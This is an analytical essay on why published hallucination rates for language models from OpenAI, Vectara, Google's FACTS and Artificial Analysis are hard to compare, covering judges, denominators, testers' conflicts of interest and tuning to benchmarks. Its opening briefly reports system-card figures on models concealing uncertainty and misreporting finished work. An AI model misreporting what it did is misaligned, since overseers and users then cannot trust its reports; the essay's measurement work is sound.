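For GPT-5.6 Sol, the July card predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misreporting of finished work than for GPT-5.5. It also seems to have predicted more fabricated facts. OpenAI downplays this increase because the rate is very low and the judge for this category has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. That caution is reasonable, but the same card still shows the model making slightly fewer factual errors on flagged conversations and possibly more fabrications on ordinary ones.

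Simulated rates are also rough estimates of real rates. When OpenAI compared the two for GPT-5.5, the simulated rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a simulated rate of 30 per 100,000 could correspond to a real rate of 20 or 45 per 100,000.

### The same model in two OpenAI reports

Even figures from one developer may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, gives these results:

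| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The unit decides whether o3 or GPT-4o comes out ahead, though both gaps are small enough to be chance.

Four months later, OpenAI tested the thinking version of GPT-5 again. According to the online outlet Aigazine's report on OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 1.1% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 7.3% of its responses contained a major error. The share of incorrect claims had fallen by three quarters, but the share of responses with a major error had risen by half.

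This would be hard to explain without a change in the test. In August, GPT-5 made about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses, and about five of those responses contained a major error. If its answers still had seven or eight claims each in December, it made about eight incorrect claims per 100 responses, yet seven responses contained a major error. Either the judge was finding many more claims in each answer, or it counted far more of the incorrect ones as major. The prompts may also have changed. The December figures can therefore be used to compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.2, which had 0.8% incorrect claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses in the same report, but they can't be compared with the August figures for o3.

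### GPT-5 on several leaderboards

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but it has figures from OpenAI and from three outside testers:

| Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara, short passages, high effort | Summaries that HHEM flags | 1.4% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT conversations with browsing, August 2025 | Incorrect claims | 4.5% |
| The same conversations | Responses with a major incorrect claim | 4.8% |
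| Vectara, short passages, minimal effort | Summaries that HHEM flags | 4.9% |
| Vectara, new articles | Summaries that HHEM flags | Above 10% |
| FACTS Search | Questions not answered correctly | 22.3% |
| FACTS Grounding | Failed responses, averaged over two judges | 30.4% |
| FACTS Parametric | Wrong answers among all questions | 31% |
| FACTS Parametric | Wrong answers among attempted questions | 36% |
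| AA-Omniscience, high effort | Wrong answers among all questions | 49% |
| AA-Omniscience, high effort | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 81% |

Some of the gaps between published rates have a single cause. The 1.4% and 4.9% rates on Vectara's short passages come from setups that differ only in reasoning effort. The two Parametric rates are calculated from the same answers with different denominators, as are the two AA-Omniscience rates.

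The rise from 4.9% to above 10% is harder to explain because Vectara changed the articles, the prompt and the version of HHEM at the same time. FACTS Grounding also uses documents, but its tasks call for long answers, vague answers fail, and its judges are strict. On Google's labeled set, those judges wrongly failed an average of 22% of the grounded responses. If they failed GPT-5's grounded answers at the same rate, most of its 30.4% would have occurred even if all its answers had been grounded.

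Parametric and AA-Omniscience both test memory without tools, and GPT-5's rates of 31% and 49% are both shares of all questions. Its rate is higher on AA-Omniscience because it answered fewer questions correctly, 39% against 56%, as one would expect with specialized questions. It did not guess much more readily there. It gave no answer to 13% of the Parametric questions, and it abstained or was only partially correct on about 12% of the AA-Omniscience questions. Its failure rate is lower on FACTS Search partly because it could look things up.

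OpenAI's own figures are low mainly because its prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Google filtered its Parametric questions for difficulty. GPT-5 could also browse the web. Both choices are fair, since people use ChatGPT with browsing, but a user who turns browsing off should expect a different rate.

Comparing rates across these tests can lead to badly wrong conclusions. On Vectara's new articles, GPT-5's rate is at least three times Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3%, but the two models would look nearly equal if that 3.3% were compared with OpenAI's 4.8% for GPT-5.

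### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two rates are directly comparable if both models got the same inputs, instructions and tools, the same version of the judge scored both with the same prompt, and the tester counted errors and abstentions the same way. Rates from different dates are comparable only if none of this changed between the tests.

Matching settings across vendors is the hardest condition to meet. Each developer defines its own "high" reasoning effort, so the label may not mean the same amount of computation at OpenAI as at Google. Some models only let users turn reasoning on or off. Testers can't make these settings equal, but they can report them with the cost of each run, so that readers don't compare one company's most expensive setting with another's cheapest.

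Even when all the conditions hold, the gap between two models' rates has to be larger than the judge's errors could produce. On Vectara's new articles, Flash-Lite had a rate of 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.6%. If HHEM raised no false alarms on Flash-Lite but missed the same share of hallucinations as it did on shorter meetings, Flash-Lite's true rate would be 5.6%. For Gemini 3 Pro to be no worse than that, HHEM would have to wrongly flag at least 8% of its faithful summaries. This could happen if Gemini 3 Pro's writing style triggers false alarms, but HHEM would have to treat the two models very differently, so the order is probably right.

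If two models have rates of 4% and 6% on the same articles, the choice of articles accounts for only about 0.7 points either way, but HHEM could produce the whole gap by wrongly flagging two percentage points more of one model's faithful summaries. Without human labels for both models, the gap is not a sound basis for choosing between them.

Rates from two different leaderboards do not meet these conditions, and neither do rates from one leaderboard before and after a change of judge, as with the two versions of FACTS Grounding.

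The direction of a difference between two models can hold across leaderboards. For example, o3 scored lower than GPT-4.1 on faithfulness to documents in three tests with different judges. Averaging the three gaps would make no sense, but their agreement in direction is better evidence than a larger gap on any one test would be.

### The interests of the testers

When Vectara announced its new dataset, it recommended two of its own products, HHEM and the Vectara Hallucination Corrector, to readers who want fewer hallucinations. High hallucination rates are good advertising for both, and the new dataset produced higher rates. This gives Vectara a motive to make all models look bad, but not to favor Google over OpenAI. The conflict of interest is a bigger concern for the order of the ranking when Vectara's own model is included.

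If the corrector mainly removes what HHEM flags, a model whose summaries pass through it will do well on the leaderboard whether or not people would find those summaries more faithful. Scoring such a system with another company's judge would show whether the improvement is specific to HHEM.

Google runs a benchmark on which its own models often lead, though OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had taken first place on Grounding by March 2026.

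The launch results also allow a small check of whether judges favor their own company's models. On the public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed 13.6% of the responses by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, and GPT-4o failed 22.6%. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the figures were 30.8% and 49.9%. GPT-4o's failure rate was about 1.7 times Gemini's for the Google model and 1.6 times for the OpenAI model. If each judge had favored its own company's model, the ratio would have been clearly higher for Google's model than for OpenAI's. This is only one pair of models, and Jacovi and colleagues did find some self-preference across the whole ranking.

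Google safeguards the ranking by keeping half of the test private, having Kaggle do the scoring, and using judges from more than one company. The first two measures protect the ranking from outside developers better than from Google itself, which commissioned the private requests and owns Kaggle. Judges from other companies protect it more, since Google can't train them, although it chooses them and writes their prompts. Having an outside organization write and hold some of the requests would be a stronger safeguard than any of these.

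Artificial Analysis does not rank any model of its own. Its grader for AA-Omniscience is a Google model, but that grader only compares a short answer with a reference, which leaves less room for favoritism.

The conflict of interest is most direct when developers test their own models, because they choose the prompts, the judge and which results to publish. Outsiders can't repeat a test on private conversations, and releasing those conversations would harm the users who wrote them. However, OpenAI published the apparent rise in fabricated facts and the weakness of its judge, even though neither helps it sell GPT-5.6.

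### Tuning to the test

A developer can tune a model to a benchmark's prompts or to its judge. A private test set guards only against tuning to the prompts, because a developer with access to the judge can still generate any number of new summaries and train a model to write ones that the judge accepts. An open version of HHEM is free to download, and Google has named its FACTS judges and published their prompts.

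FACTS Grounding has a built-in check for tuning, since a model tuned to the public prompts should score higher on them than on the private ones. At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental scored 82.9% on the public half and 84.3% on the private half, a difference well within chance. These scores are mainly useful as a baseline, because other developers hadn't yet seen the public prompts. If a later model scored five points higher on the public half, that would be good evidence of tuning.

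Vectara's original passages were public for about two years, so tuning to those passages is another possible reason several models did much worse on the new private articles. Vectara could test this by scoring the same models on fresh short news passages with the old prompt and the old HHEM. A model tuned to the old passages would do noticeably worse on the fresh ones.

In describing the flagged conversations, OpenAI does not say whether it kept them out of training. For some other tests in the Astra card, it says that it built them after training had finished, or that half of the prompts came from an attacker model it had kept out of training. If OpenAI had trained Astra on users' corrections from the flagged conversations, the model would repeat fewer of the flagged errors without becoming more reliable on anything else. Nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI did this.

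### What a published rate should disclose

Some proposals for better reporting already exist. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state how heavily they penalize wrong answers, while Fiedler wants testers to measure a judge's errors separately for each model. Either would make a leaderboard more informative, but rates from two developers would still describe different prompts. To compare those, a reader needs at least the following:

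| Item | OpenAI, August 2026 | Vectara, new articles | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Named by month | Named | Named |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated for this test | Named for some models | Not published with the scores |
| Inputs | Described, private | Described, private | Half public |
| Judge | A model with web access, not named | HHEM-2.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
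| Unit | Claims and responses | Summaries | Responses |
| Abstentions | Not stated | Separate answer rate | Vague answers fail |
| Judge's errors against human labels | Not stated | Measured on other texts | Measured on 320 responses |

OpenAI's update is the best on the unit of measurement, because it reports rates in two units, but the worst on the judge model. Google is the most open about its judges' errors, even though those errors are large.

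Developers should also publish raw shares, not just a single rate. Kalai and colleagues do this for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Readers can calculate whichever rate they need from these three numbers. For example, GPT-5 thinking mini was wrong on 54% of the questions it attempted, and o4-mini on 76%.

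For long answers, the equivalent is the number of claims per response, which OpenAI's 2025 chart included. Length can matter even when a developer compares only its own models. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters per response, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. If Sol's answers to the hallucination prompts were also a fifth shorter, it would have made about a fifth fewer errors per response with no gain in accuracy. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, Sol's answers were slightly longer. Shorter answers could explain only part of a 60% reduction, but readers shouldn't have to estimate how much. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points, but it describes no such adjustment for hallucination rates.

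A published rate needs a date and a record of corrections. Nineteen days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's health scores because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. It recorded the correction in a change log, so anyone who had quoted the old scores could see why they no longer matched the card.

The most useful step would be for a tester that sells neither models nor detectors to run every company's models on the same private prompts and have people label a sample of each model's outputs. This would be expensive. Estimating a 5% hallucination rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-checked outputs. Niwa and colleagues paid roughly $85 per answer to have claims checked against web pages, which would come to about $150,000 per model. Checking summaries against a supplied article should be cheaper, and a good judge model would reduce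 the number of labels somewhat. But a tester who covered ten models and repeated the work with every major release would still need a budget in the millions.
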